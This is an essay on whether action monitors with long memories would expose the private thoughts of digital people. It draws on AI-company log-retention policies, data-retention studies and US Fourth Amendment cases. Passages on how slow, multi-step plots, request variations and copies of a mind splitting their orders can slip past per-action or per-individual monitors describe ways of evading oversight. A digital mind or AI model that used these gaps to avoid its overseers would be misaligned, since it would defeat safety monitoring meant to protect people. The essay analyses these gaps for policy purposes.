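# The privacy cost of monitors that keep long records of a digital person's actions

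## What is being watched, and why the watcher needs a memory

The EA Forum's *digital person* entry defines a digital person as a person running on digital computing hardware. Such a mind could be a whole-brain emulation, a program that mirrors the causal structure of a brain down to some chosen level of detail, or an advanced AI with no biological original. The entry notes that Holden Karnofsky uses the term for both emulated humans and their digital "descendants". Calling such a mind a person assumes that it has moral claims of its own, so that how others treat it matters for its own sake.

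A society with digital people will want to stop them from doing harm, as it does with everyone else. One proposal is to police a digital person's actions in the world without reading its thoughts. But someone can do harm slowly, through steps that each look innocent. To catch this, a monitor has to keep records and link them, perhaps over years, and those records may reveal the thoughts that the proposal was meant to keep private. It is still unclear how much privacy would be lost and whether better engineering could prevent the loss.

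Nobody has built a monitor of this kind because, as far as anyone can tell, there is no digital person to monitor. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. On Shiller's account, today's AI systems have morally important interests only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy those theories in some way that is not obvious. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, but counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Brain emulation looks further off. In September 2026, people online made a fruit fly's wiring diagram appear to play video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. The diagram gives the number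 of connections between neurons but not their exact strength and delay.

Leaving digital people entirely unwatched would also harm people, including digital people. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that somebody could create, imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. They conclude that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing such minds, including privately owned machines. They also expect that AIs with criminal intentions may need close surveillance for a time. The current dispute is therefore mostly about where the overseer should look.

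### Inside the mind, or at its edge

An overseer can monitor a digital person by reading its internal states or by checking its actuation. Actuation is any effect that a digital person has outside its own computation, such as sending a message, placing an order or moving a machine. An action monitor checks actuation and does not read internal states.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation named Emma who lives in a company's laboratory while the company shapes her goals. Her makers constantly watch both her behaviour and her cognition, usually without her knowledge, because they want to learn how she thinks when she believes no one is watching. Bradley and Saad hold that this probably wrongs her. Her later approval would count for little if the company had produced it by deceiving her and rewriting her beliefs. Interpretability research,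 which tries to work out what an AI model's internal computations represent, already raises a similar worry. *AI Welfare*, a survey by the research group MINT, reports Long, Sebo and Sims's argument that reading a system's computations in this way raises privacy concerns if the system is morally significant.

The law has long stopped short of judging human thoughts. O'Callaghan and Shiner, in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, quote an English judge who supposedly remarked in 1477 that the thought of man is not triable because the devil himself does not know it. The judge's reason was that nobody could get at a thought. That reason doesn't apply to a digital person, whose internal states are stored in the memory of a machine that somebody else may own, so anyone who wants the overseer to stay out of those states has to give a better one.

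The usual argument against punishing thought, that thoughts harm nobody outside the mind that has them, is weaker than it sounds. Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?*, lists the harm principle (the doctrine that the state may punish only what harms others) among the inadequate rationales for the ban on thought crime, and appeals instead to a right of mental integrity. Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, sees a particular difficulty with intentions. A belief is easy to call harmless because it does not aim at action, but an intention to break the law does. Wallace-Wolf argues for protecting such intentions anyway, on the ground that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, and that thinking partly consists in intending whatever one takes to be warranted, even when one is mistaken. This matters for monitoring because intentions are what an overseer would hope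 to find.

A sufficiently capable AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there, which Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime". An overseer that never looks inside the AI would miss this. Anyone who limits policing to actions has to accept that gap or make a special rule for it.

The other argument for staying outside is about freedom, and it is stronger. Levin (2023), writing about devices that decode brain signals, cites the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need a good measure of privacy to make up their minds freely and develop new ideas. A mind that expects to be read will avoid thoughts it wants to keep private. This applies only to minds that know or suspect they are being read, and Emma mostly does not. For her, the simpler objection is that nobody asked for her consent. Shaheed's report to the United Nations, *Freedom of thought*, examines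 freedom from having to disclose one's thoughts separately from freedom from punishment for them. By that distinction, an overseer that reads everything takes away the first freedom even if it never punishes anyone.

Orders and messages seem different from thoughts because they affect other people and the person has already shown them to whoever receives them. Policing only actions can therefore look like a fair compromise, but Bradley and Saad do not treat watching behaviour as harmless. They compare Emma with the citizens of a futuristic totalitarian state, whose activities as well as thoughts are under constant surveillance.

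### Four parts in two years

Slow harm is harm that someone builds up over time from steps that each look harmless. Suppose a digital person orders four different machine parts, one each in months 1, 8, 16 and 24. Each order is lawful, and many other customers buy each part for ordinary reasons, but together the four parts make a machine that the law prohibits. A human partner assembles the machine somewhere the monitor does not cover, so the order in month 24 is the last step the monitor can check.

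The parts are A, B, C and D. A monitor's rule *f* gives 1 for "alarm" or 0 for "no alarm" on a single order. Every order is lawful and ordinary, so *f*(A) = *f*(B) = *f*(C) = *f*(D) = 0. A monitor that judges each order alone therefore raises no alarm over the two years, and the partner builds the machine.

A stricter rule does not fix this. Setting *f*(D) = 1 would catch the plot in month 24, but it would also raise an alarm about every customer who buys only D. Suppose two people order D on the same day, and one already has A, B and C while the other has bought nothing. The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict unless its internal state depends on what happened in months 1, 8 and 16. A monitor with such a state has a memory. A long-memory monitor is an action monitor that keeps information about past actions so that it can link them with later ones.

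For this one machine, the monitor would need only a tiny memory. It could keep a four-item checklist for each person and raise an alarm when it ticked the last item. But that works only because the example names the four parts in advance. In *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting AI misuse across separate sessions, the defining difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which harmless-looking pieces will matter.

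Companies that sell access to AI models have run into the same problem with their customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety checks for customers whose data it does not store look at each interaction individually, and that harmful intentions often become clear only across several. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief with a stolen access key is even harder to spot, because each request looks ordinary. These companies have a commercial reason to promise customers that they store nothing, so they are more believable when they say they need a memory.

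Two features of digital people make the example harder than the human version. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, stress how easily software copies itself. If four copies of one mind each ordered a single part, a monitor that files its records by individual would hold four histories, each with one innocent-looking purchase. They also think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a person would experience 2,000 years during the 24 months from nothing to a finished machine, so a log of those months would cover far more of a life than any file on a human ever has.

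### Seeing, keeping and telling

"The monitor knows about the orders" can mean that the monitor *sees* the orders (they reach it), *keeps* something about them in memory, or *tells* somebody about them through its output. Everything the monitor holds in memory at a given moment is its monitor state, whether that is a full log or a few counters. The smallest useful output is a verdict, such as "alarm" or "no alarm" about one person.

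Two monitors can see the same things and raise the same alarms but store very different amounts. One might see the full text of every order, keep only a four-item checklist, and report nothing until the last item is ticked. Another might see the same text, store all of it for ten years, and raise the same single alarm on the same day. The person being watched could not tell the two apart by their verdicts, but a thief who broke into the second would get a decade of that person's correspondence rather than a checklist.

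Bostrom and Shulman describe an inspector, itself a digital mind, that has full access to a private computer, reports only whether criminal activity is going on, and then discards its memory of the visit. Such an inspector might well catch the four-part plot in month 8, since it could find the plan in the planner's mind. An action monitor does not read the planner's memory, which holds the connection between the orders, so it has to rebuild that connection from records. It therefore needs a long memory partly because of the decision to respect the mind.

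OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, examines and keeps a lot of data but reveals little of it to OpenAI's staff. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer holds. The staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

Privacy can fail at each point. Others can steal the records a monitor keeps, demand them by court order or analyse them later with better tools. Even a one-word message can expose a person, because the recipient of an alarm in month 24 learns that this person now has all four parts, whatever they are for. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking" if it built an accurate model of their inner thoughts from readily observable public behaviour. If they are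 right, a monitor may intrude just by what it sees, even if it leaks and reports nothing.

### The dilemma

The argument against the bargain runs as follows.

1. A digital person can do serious harm through a series of actions that each look harmless.
2. A monitor that checks only actuation can catch such harm only if it keeps information about earlier actions and links it with later ones.
3. Nobody knows in advance which actions will matter or how far apart they will lie, so the monitor must keep a lot of information for a long time.
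4. A long and detailed action history, meaning the stored record of one person's monitored actions, allows whoever can analyse it to infer that person's beliefs, aims and intentions.
5. The point of checking only actuation was to leave those private.

Policing only actions therefore either lets slow harm through or reveals, by inference, much of what the monitor was not supposed to read. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny given the example. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4, and whether some safeguard can prevent the inference in premise 4.

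There are four views on what to do with these records. Some people would keep them because they think slow harm is the worse danger. Others would delete them after a fixed time and accept missing the slowest plots. A third group would let the monitor keep what it needs but disclose only totals or verdicts. The most technical proposal is to compute on the records in encrypted or sealed form, so that the monitor can link actions without anyone being able to read the records.

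Which view is best depends on three questions. The first is how much a monitor must remember to catch slow harm. If a few counters are enough, premise 3 is false and most of the dilemma disappears. The second is how much anyone can infer about a mind from its actions. If the answer is very little, long records are nearly harmless, at least to mental privacy, which is a person's control over others' access to their thoughts. The third is whether a protected record stays protected for as long as it exists, despite break-ins, changes of government and new methods of analysis.

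All the evidence on these questions comes from work on other subjects. Proofs about what a monitor with limited memory can distinguish apply almost unchanged, because they hold for any monitor, whoever it watches. Findings from the surveillance of humans are less safe to apply, because humans cannot copy themselves or run fast enough to experience a thousand years between two purchases. Systems that monitor AI use have the most similar engineering, but they are meant to protect the customer's privacy and treat the AI model as a tool or a hazard.

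## The case for keeping long action histories

The basic reason for keeping long action histories is that an overseer who starts watching someone now can't observe what they did earlier. If a digital person comes under suspicion in month 24, the overseer can't retrieve the orders from months 1, 8 and 16, even with a warrant, unless somebody stored them. People who investigate human crime give the same reason.

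From 2008, German law required phone and internet companies to store data about who contacted whom and from where. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in March 2010. Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues (2011), in *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, examined whether losing that data had left gaps in public protection. According to the English text of their conclusions (Max Planck Institute, 2022), investigators report that nothing adequately replaces old data once a company has deleted it. The loss matters most when victims come forward late, as they often do after phishing and other internet fraud.

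Old records also help investigators assign blame. Suppose the four-part machine has caused damage, and investigators learn that one of forty copies of the same mind ordered the parts. The copies share their skills, their way of writing and their memories up to the moment of copying, so investigators can tell them apart only from a record of what each one did afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman think that closely related copies might share some responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what they did years ago. Even if the copies shared responsibility, investigators would still have to trace the orders to the right family of copies.

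The same record can clear people, such as a customer who orders part D without ever having bought the other three.

Supporters can also argue that action records make overseers less likely to read a digital person's thoughts. German investigators told the Max Planck Institute researchers that call records had previously helped them decide whose conversations to intercept. Many feared they would intercept more people without those records, and some phone companies reported signs of this. Similarly, an overseer with no record of a digital person's actions might ask to read that person's thoughts instead.

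### Protecting the people in the records

A victim held inside someone else's computer cannot call for help, so Bostrom and Shulman want some equivalent of child protection services for digital minds. They point out that software piracy could amount to kidnapping or human trafficking if the software is a person. A group of copies might also earn its living from knowledge that every copy has, so a single theft could ruin the whole group.

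Action histories could give early warning of some of these crimes. A monitor that keeps them can detect when a person who has sent messages every day for six years suddenly falls silent, or when two computers in different countries start placing orders in the same person's name. A monitor that checks each action alone would miss the silence, because there is no action to check.

A mind created inside a sealed computer and never let out can't act on the outside world, so it has no action history. Finding it requires inspecting the hardware, which is what Bostrom and Shulman defend. They expect that once most citizens and most work are digital, even minimum wage and worker safety laws may have to apply inside privately owned computers. But their proposed inspector forgets each visit after reporting on it, so storing records for years needs a further justification. One possible justification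 is that only a lasting record of the computer's activity would expose an owner who copied a mind without its consent, made the copy work for a week and erased it before the next inspection.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom has also made a much broader argument about surveillance, the vulnerable world hypothesis, which applies to people in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity may one day draw a black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself.

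Suppose someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city using materials anybody can buy. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use it and could not be deterred by punishment. In a population of a billion, that is more than a thousand people. States would have to stop each of them during the preparations, which would require watching everyone closely. Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck whose cameras and microphones feed an AI system that looks for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person per year, tagging the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

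Bostrom argues only that a general ability to survive such inventions would require extremely effective preventive policing, backed by mass surveillance, and better ways of solving global coordination problems. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He accepts that the same system could help a despot stay in power, and leaves open whether the protection would be worth that risk.

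A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so Bostrom considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. This approach works less well for records than for cameras. If someone publishes a recipe for a weapon on Monday, cameras switched on that evening will show who buys the ingredients from then on, but only an old purchase record will show who already has them.

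Bostrom's argument applies only to acts that could devastate civilisation and that nearly everyone wants to prevent, so it doesn't justify keeping a digital person's records for years in case they have committed fraud.

### Thirty days at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic has made the clearest recent case for keeping records. Since 9 June 2026, it has by default kept every prompt that customers send to its most capable models, and every output, for 30 days. The rule began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by November Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) listed six models. It applies on every platform that offers them, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it also overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic had promised to store nothing. Individual subscribers saw no change because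 Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic keeps the records so that it can link requests, which it hopes will help it catch campaigns such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives a simpler example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Someone defending the company might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

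By default, no Anthropic staff can read the records. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The records are deleted automatically after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called its data retention rule essential against attacks that span several requests, but predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt the company's business, especially if competitors did not follow. Businesses did object, because the rule made it difficult to use the best models with sensitive information, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In September Anthropic offered to temporarily go back to storing nothing for eligible customers,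 until they could keep the records on their own servers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported in November that this option had arrived.

That concession makes "essential" seem slightly too strong. However, Anthropic limited the exemption to eligible organisations, mainly for their own internal applications, kept checking their requests in real time, and reserved the right to withdraw the exemption. This looks more like a decision to trust certain customers temporarily than a finding that the monitor doesn't need a memory.

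The rule covers how people and organisations use AI as well as how AI agents behave. The same log may hold a human attacker's request and the commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produces at each step of a long task. The record of those commands is the closest existing thing to a digital person's action history, but the customers who objected were worried about their own secrets, not the agent's.

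Thirty days is also very short for detecting slow harm. In the four-part plot, the log would never contain more than one order at a time. Catching that plot would require a retention window (how long a record is kept before deletion) of nearly two years. But a person running at a thousand times human speed would live through about 82 years in 30 days, so a whole conspiracy could fit inside the window if none of its steps had to wait for a delivery.

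### What long records have caught

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records went back five years and showed which numbers were in contact, but not what anybody said. Once analysts had reasonable suspicion about a number, they could look up its contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those in turn. Much as with a long-memory monitor, the hope was that a longer record would show more connections, and that the extra steps might reveal a go-between whose own calls looked ordinary.

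In 2014 a federal privacy and civil liberties board with access to classified material reviewed the programme's results. The intelligence agencies had listed 12 cases in which the programme had contributed to a success. The board could not find one in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and knew of no case in which the records had led directly to the discovery of an unknown plot or the disruption of an attack. In seven years the records had arguably identified one unknown suspect. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

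One of the cases was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The crucial lead came from emails to an al-Qaeda courier the NSA was already monitoring. The bulk phone records played no part in stopping the plot, and only later helped corroborate information about a conspirator investigators already knew about.

The records were somewhat more useful for ruling things out. In five of the 12 cases, they indicated that a known suspect or plot had no contacts in the United States, which saved investigators from following false leads. This gives some support to the claim that long records can clear people, although here they mostly ruled out links to the United States rather than anyone's guilt.

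This is little to gain from five years of a nation's phone records, but the board's review shows only that a central archive added little to the records and investigative methods that already existed. Phone companies had to keep call records for 18 months anyway, and the FBI had usually obtained the same information by other means. If nobody else keeps a digital person's action history, the monitor's copy would be the only one, and losing it would matter more.

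A 2006 EU directive required member states to make communications companies store traffic and location data for between six months and two years. Countries adopted it at different times and several later dropped it, so researchers can compare crime with and without the rule.

The Max Planck Institute researchers examined clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve, from 1987 to 2010 and found no sign that the end of traffic data retention in Germany had changed them. Switzerland had kept such data for about ten years and did not solve systematically more crime. The German test was weak, though, because a temporary court order had restricted the use of the data even while the law was in force, and the authorities had not recorded how often it helped. National clearance rates also mostly reflect ordinary offences, so they would barely change if retained data solved a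 handful of complex cases. The police officers interviewed described at least two cases in which they had failed to avert a threat to someone's life because they could not get traffic data.

A later review by the European Parliament's research service, quoted in Breyer's *Study*, similarly found no direct correlation between retention laws and crime statistics. Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the Parliament, published the finding under a headline that retention has no impact on crime, which is a stronger claim than the researchers made.

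More recent work does find an effect. *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) compared regions that had introduced retention with regions that had not yet done so, using data from 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019. The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), which describes a later version of the study with 11 countries, reports that property crime, including fraud, was 7 to 8% lower two years after retention began, while violent crime did not change significantly. The police solved only slightly more cases, so Maennig attributes most of the fall to people becoming more afraid of being caught, but warns that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

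The result deserves some caution because its sign depends on the statistical method. When Maennig and Wilhelm ran a standard regression in the 2023 version, property crime appeared to be about 5% *higher* one year after retention began. They had good reason to distrust this figure, because the standard method can use regions that already have retention as a baseline for regions that adopt it later. If the law works better in some places than in others, that comparison can make a real fall in crime look like a rise. Their preferred method avoids it.

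If deterrence is the main benefit, counting caught plotters understates what a monitor achieves, because the monitor might discourage many slow plots without raising an alarm. But the evidence for deterrence comes from theft and fraud, and we can learn little from it about someone patient enough to spend two years on four orders. Even without better evidence, Germany is preparing a law that would require companies to store connection data for three months, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the European Commission is considering new rules for the whole EU.

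### A million false alarms

Slow plotters are presumably rare, so even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a billion digital people are secretly assembling a prohibited machine. A monitor that flags 99% of the plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about a million other people.

True alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alarms: 0.001 × 999,999,900 ≈ 1,000,000

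Chance that a flagged person is a plotter: 99 / (99 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001

About one alarm in 10,000 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in ten million. This calculation assumes that the monitor checks each person once. If it checked everyone every month, with an independent 0.1% chance of error each time, it would wrongly flag about 2.4% of innocent people over two years, or 24 million people.

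A longer memory can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that over two years, 1% of a population of 1 billion buys each of the four parts, and that buying one part doesn't make anyone more likely to buy another. A monitor that raised an alarm about part D alone would flag 10 million people, while one that waited for all four parts would flag only about 10 innocent people (0.01⁴ × 1 billion).

That is an impressive improvement, but it assumes that purchases are independent, and a hobbyist who buys one part is likely to want the others. The monitor also has to be set to look for those four parts in particular. If it checked for 10,000 combinations, each as rare as this one, coincidence would produce about 100,000 alarms.

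Supporters of long records can reply that an alarm can start an inquiry that becomes more intrusive only as the evidence grows, and that it does not have to end in punishment. The NSA's phone records worked roughly like this, producing leads that the FBI then had to investigate. At Anthropic, an automated flag lets a human reviewer open a conversation but does not settle anything by itself.

Suppose a second automated check clears 99.9% of the innocent people the first check flagged and misses 1% of the plotters. That leaves about 1,000 of the million innocent people, along with 98 plotters. A human investigator then asks each remaining person what the parts are for. If that clears 99% of the innocent people and again misses 1% of the plotters, about 10 innocent people and 97 plotters remain. Nearly all of the million innocent people would never learn that the monitor had flagged them.

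The arithmetic works only if each check uses new evidence. A second program that reads the same purchases as the first will flag the hobbyist again. Getting new evidence means reading more of the person's history, questioning them or, eventually, looking into their mind. A graded inquiry spares a million people from punishment by examining them more closely. If humans did the second check and spent an hour on each person, about 500 of them would have to work full-time for a year.

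An inquiry can also harm people before it clears them, for instance by freezing their orders while investigators decide. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation even to misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with those of the people around them, for restrictions imposed for public safety. An innocent person whose business a false alarm halted for a month would have at least as strong a claim.

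## The case that a long action history exposes the mind

A hobbyist and someone plotting harm can buy the same four parts in the same months. To tell them apart without questioning either, a monitor has to infer why each wants the parts. Critics of long records object that a monitor able to do this already has access to the part of the mind that should stay private.

1. Reading someone's thoughts without permission is wrong because it gives others access to mental content that the person wanted to keep private.
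2. A long and detailed action history gives that kind of access to whoever can analyse it.
3. A long-memory monitor therefore does what policing only actuation was meant to avoid.

The second premise depends partly on how accurate the inferences are, which can be measured and varies widely. People also disagree about whether inferring a thought counts as access to it.

### What mental privacy covers

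Most of the philosophy of mental privacy comes from a debate about brain implants and scanners. The Neurorights Foundation, a group that advocates new human rights to protect the brain, proposes that any data obtained by measuring neural activity should stay private, and that people should be able to have it deleted. That rule would not cover an action history. It might not even protect the internal states of an AI with no biological original, since such an AI has no neurons to measure.

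The ethicist Marcello Ienca distinguishes "neuroprivacy", the protection of brain data, from "mental privacy", the protection of mental information "however collected or inferred". On Ienca's definition, an overseer who learns of a digital person's plan without consent has intruded in the same way whether they read it in the person's memory or inferred it from a record of the person's orders.

The following example gives a good reason to prefer this broader definition. Suppose a man intends to leave his wife and has told nobody. A stranger might learn this from a brain scanner much better than today's, from his diary, or from a phone that shows two visits to a divorce lawyer and one to a small flat across town. He loses the same secret in each case, so it would be odd to say that only the scan invaded his mental privacy.

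Learning his plan from the phone is digital mind reading, which means learning about someone's mental life from the data they produce by using digital technology. Natural mind reading, by contrast, uses cues such as a friend's face, and neurotechnological mind reading uses brain signals. Digital mind reading may also expose something the person doesn't know yet. Researchers have used typing patterns to detect early Parkinson's disease and voice recordings to look for signs of bipolar disorder.

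In Scientific American's *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy*, the ethicist Laura Cabrera doubts the claim, made by some defenders of special protection for brain data, that a brain recording is different because it gives direct access to the mind. Filters and algorithms process the recording before anyone looks at it. The same surge of activity might mean fear or excitement, so the analyst also needs to know about the person's behaviour and situation. The piece summarises an article by Cabrera and Daniel Susser, who argue that the privacy risks of neurotechnology are similar to those of everyday online surveillance, and that even a browser history can reveal highly sensitive information. They offer this partly as a reason to worry less about brain devices, but it is equally a reason to worry more about action histories.

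Rainey, in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, argues that a brain recording could not settle what someone is thinking even if the technology were accurate. One example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the metal people there call gold has a different chemical structure. A person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could have the same thing going on in their heads and still be thinking about different metals, because what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Rainey therefore prefers to say that brain data let researchers *predict* mental states.

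Rainey uses this point to argue that claims about mind-reading machines are exaggerated, but it also supports the case against long-memory monitors. If the content of a thought depends partly on the world, a log of a person's actions in the world contains evidence that a scan lacks. For example, a scan of a digital person's internal states might show that it is waiting anxiously for a delivery but not what it ordered, which is recorded in the order log.

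Rainey also cites Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis. On their view, a notebook that someone relies on as they would on their own memory can be part of their mind. Suppose a digital person keeps such notes on a rented server in another country. Saving a note there counts as actuation, so a monitor that logs it in full holds a copy of what the person was thinking, and nobody has to infer it. Even people who reject Clark and Chalmers's view should find it strange that the same note is a protected thought on one machine and a monitored action on another. Exempting private notes would barely weaken the monitor, because a plotter can already keep the plan in its own memory. But someone would have to check that the notes really are private, since two people who share a file can use it to send messages.

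The complaint here is only about access to the mind, whereas mental integrity, the right Mendlow invokes against thought crime, is often about interference with it. Cassinadri's *The Right to Mental Integrity* (2025) counts interference as a violation only if it happens without consent, bypasses the person's reasoning and causes mental harm. A monitor that only reads someone's orders hasn't altered their mind, so under this definition the objection to it has to rest on privacy.

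### Violating privacy by thinking

Bostrom and Shulman use an analogy to support their suggestion that an AI might violate privacy "merely by thinking." An AI could use ordinary photographs of clothed people to show what they look like naked. Simple versions of this software already exist, and the public disapproved of them. The software collects nothing new, and the photographs may have been available to everyone, so any violation must come from what it does with them. They think the same could be true of an AI that models someone's inner thoughts.

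The analogy is imperfect. People object to these pictures partly because someone displays them, and the pictures humiliate their subjects even when the computer has guessed wrong. It is less clear that an accurate model nobody else ever sees violates privacy. A colleague who correctly guesses that you are jealous hasn't violated your privacy. Bostrom and Shulman have something far more detailed in mind, but they call the violation only "conceivable", and they put forward their paper's propositions very tentatively.

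Even if they are right, a ban on building such models would be hard to enforce. A model that stays inside the monitor has no outside effect, so an auditor could find it only by inspecting the monitor's internal states. If the monitor is itself a digital mind, like Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, the auditor would have to read one mind to protect another. An auditor could more easily check which records the monitor holds.

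A monitor can apply the four-item checklist without estimating what the buyer wants, but the checklist flags the hobbyists too. To clear them without asking questions, the monitor would have to look at what else they bought, whom they wrote to and whether they had ever shown an interest in the finished machine, all of which is evidence about their aims. Unless innocent people almost never assemble the dangerous combination, a monitor that uses only records must be good at inferring intentions to keep false alarms very low. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends long records by saying that they reveal little about the mind, because records that reveal too little to expose an innocent person's aims probably also reveal too little to identify a plotter's.

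### The mosaic theory

American courts have faced a similar problem with police tracking. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Under the usual test, the police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Following someone in public normally doesn't count as a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search because the car was in plain view on public roads.

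According to the mosaic theory, a series of observations can amount to a search even if no single observation does, because together they reveal things that none reveals alone. This reverses the roles in the four-part plot, since here the police take the harmless-looking steps and the harm is what they learn by combining them.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog on American law, quotes an appeals court passage with the theory's best-known wording. A long record lets an observer deduce what someone does repeatedly, what they do not do, and what they do "ensemble", meaning in combination. A digital person's record might show that it writes to a bereavement group every Sunday, that it has stopped writing to its brother, and that it hired a lawyer and a removal firm in the same week. An observer could discover the silence towards the brother only from a record complete enough to show that the messages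 stopped.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) recounts how the theory entered the Court's reasoning. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. The Court decided the case on trespass grounds, but five justices, in two concurring opinions, thought the tracking itself invaded privacy. Samuel Alito argued that following someone for a long time had always been difficult and expensive, so people reasonably expected the police not to secretly record every movement of their car. Sonia Sotomayor added that even brief monitoring can reveal a great deal about someone's family, politics, religion and sex life.

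In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court based a holding on this reasoning. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements. The justices worried in particular that the records covered everyone, whether or not the police suspected them, and that they let the police trace people's past movements. The same features make action histories useful against slow harm. The Court left open whether the police could obtain less than seven days of records without conducting a search.

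Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, has long objected that courts cannot say when a mosaic begins. If tracking one trip is not a search but tracking a month of trips is, some particular trip must have made the difference, and an officer needs to know which one before starting. Digital people make this problem worse, because a six-hour limit written for humans would let the police collect a record of about 250 days in the life of someone running at a thousand times human speed. If the police held short records of forty copies of one mind, a court would also have to decide whether they had forty small mosaics or one large one.

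The Court had a chance to draw the line in *Chatrie*. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The police started with 19 devices, got two hours of movements for nine of them, and ended with three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

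The government argued that two hours of data was too little to reveal much about anyone's life. Kerr also thought there had probably been no search, partly because Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. But in a brief, Kerr (2026) urged the Court not to rely on how short the record was.

On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason, and three dissented. Kagan noted that two hours of data can be enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or attendance at a political rally. She also used a version of Kerr's line-drawing problem against the government. If officers could freely take six hours of data, she asked, could they request 6 a.m. to noon and then come back for 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.?

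Kagan's more important reason was that the two hours came from a database of nearly everything a phone's owner had done. The government could choose any few hours from that database, which gave it what she called a "virtual panopticon". Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) contrasts the few hours that the police examined with the unlimited period they could have examined.

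The justices sent Chatrie's case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at every stage, and whether prosecutors could use the evidence anyway because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Alito, in dissent, called Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence excluded "virtually zero". The technique may already be obsolete, because Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

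Commentators disagree about how much the decision changed. Alito warned of "seismic waves" in Fourth Amendment law. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers that overblown and describes the decision as mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removed its time limit. Kerr, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, called the opinion surprising and broadly in favour of privacy.

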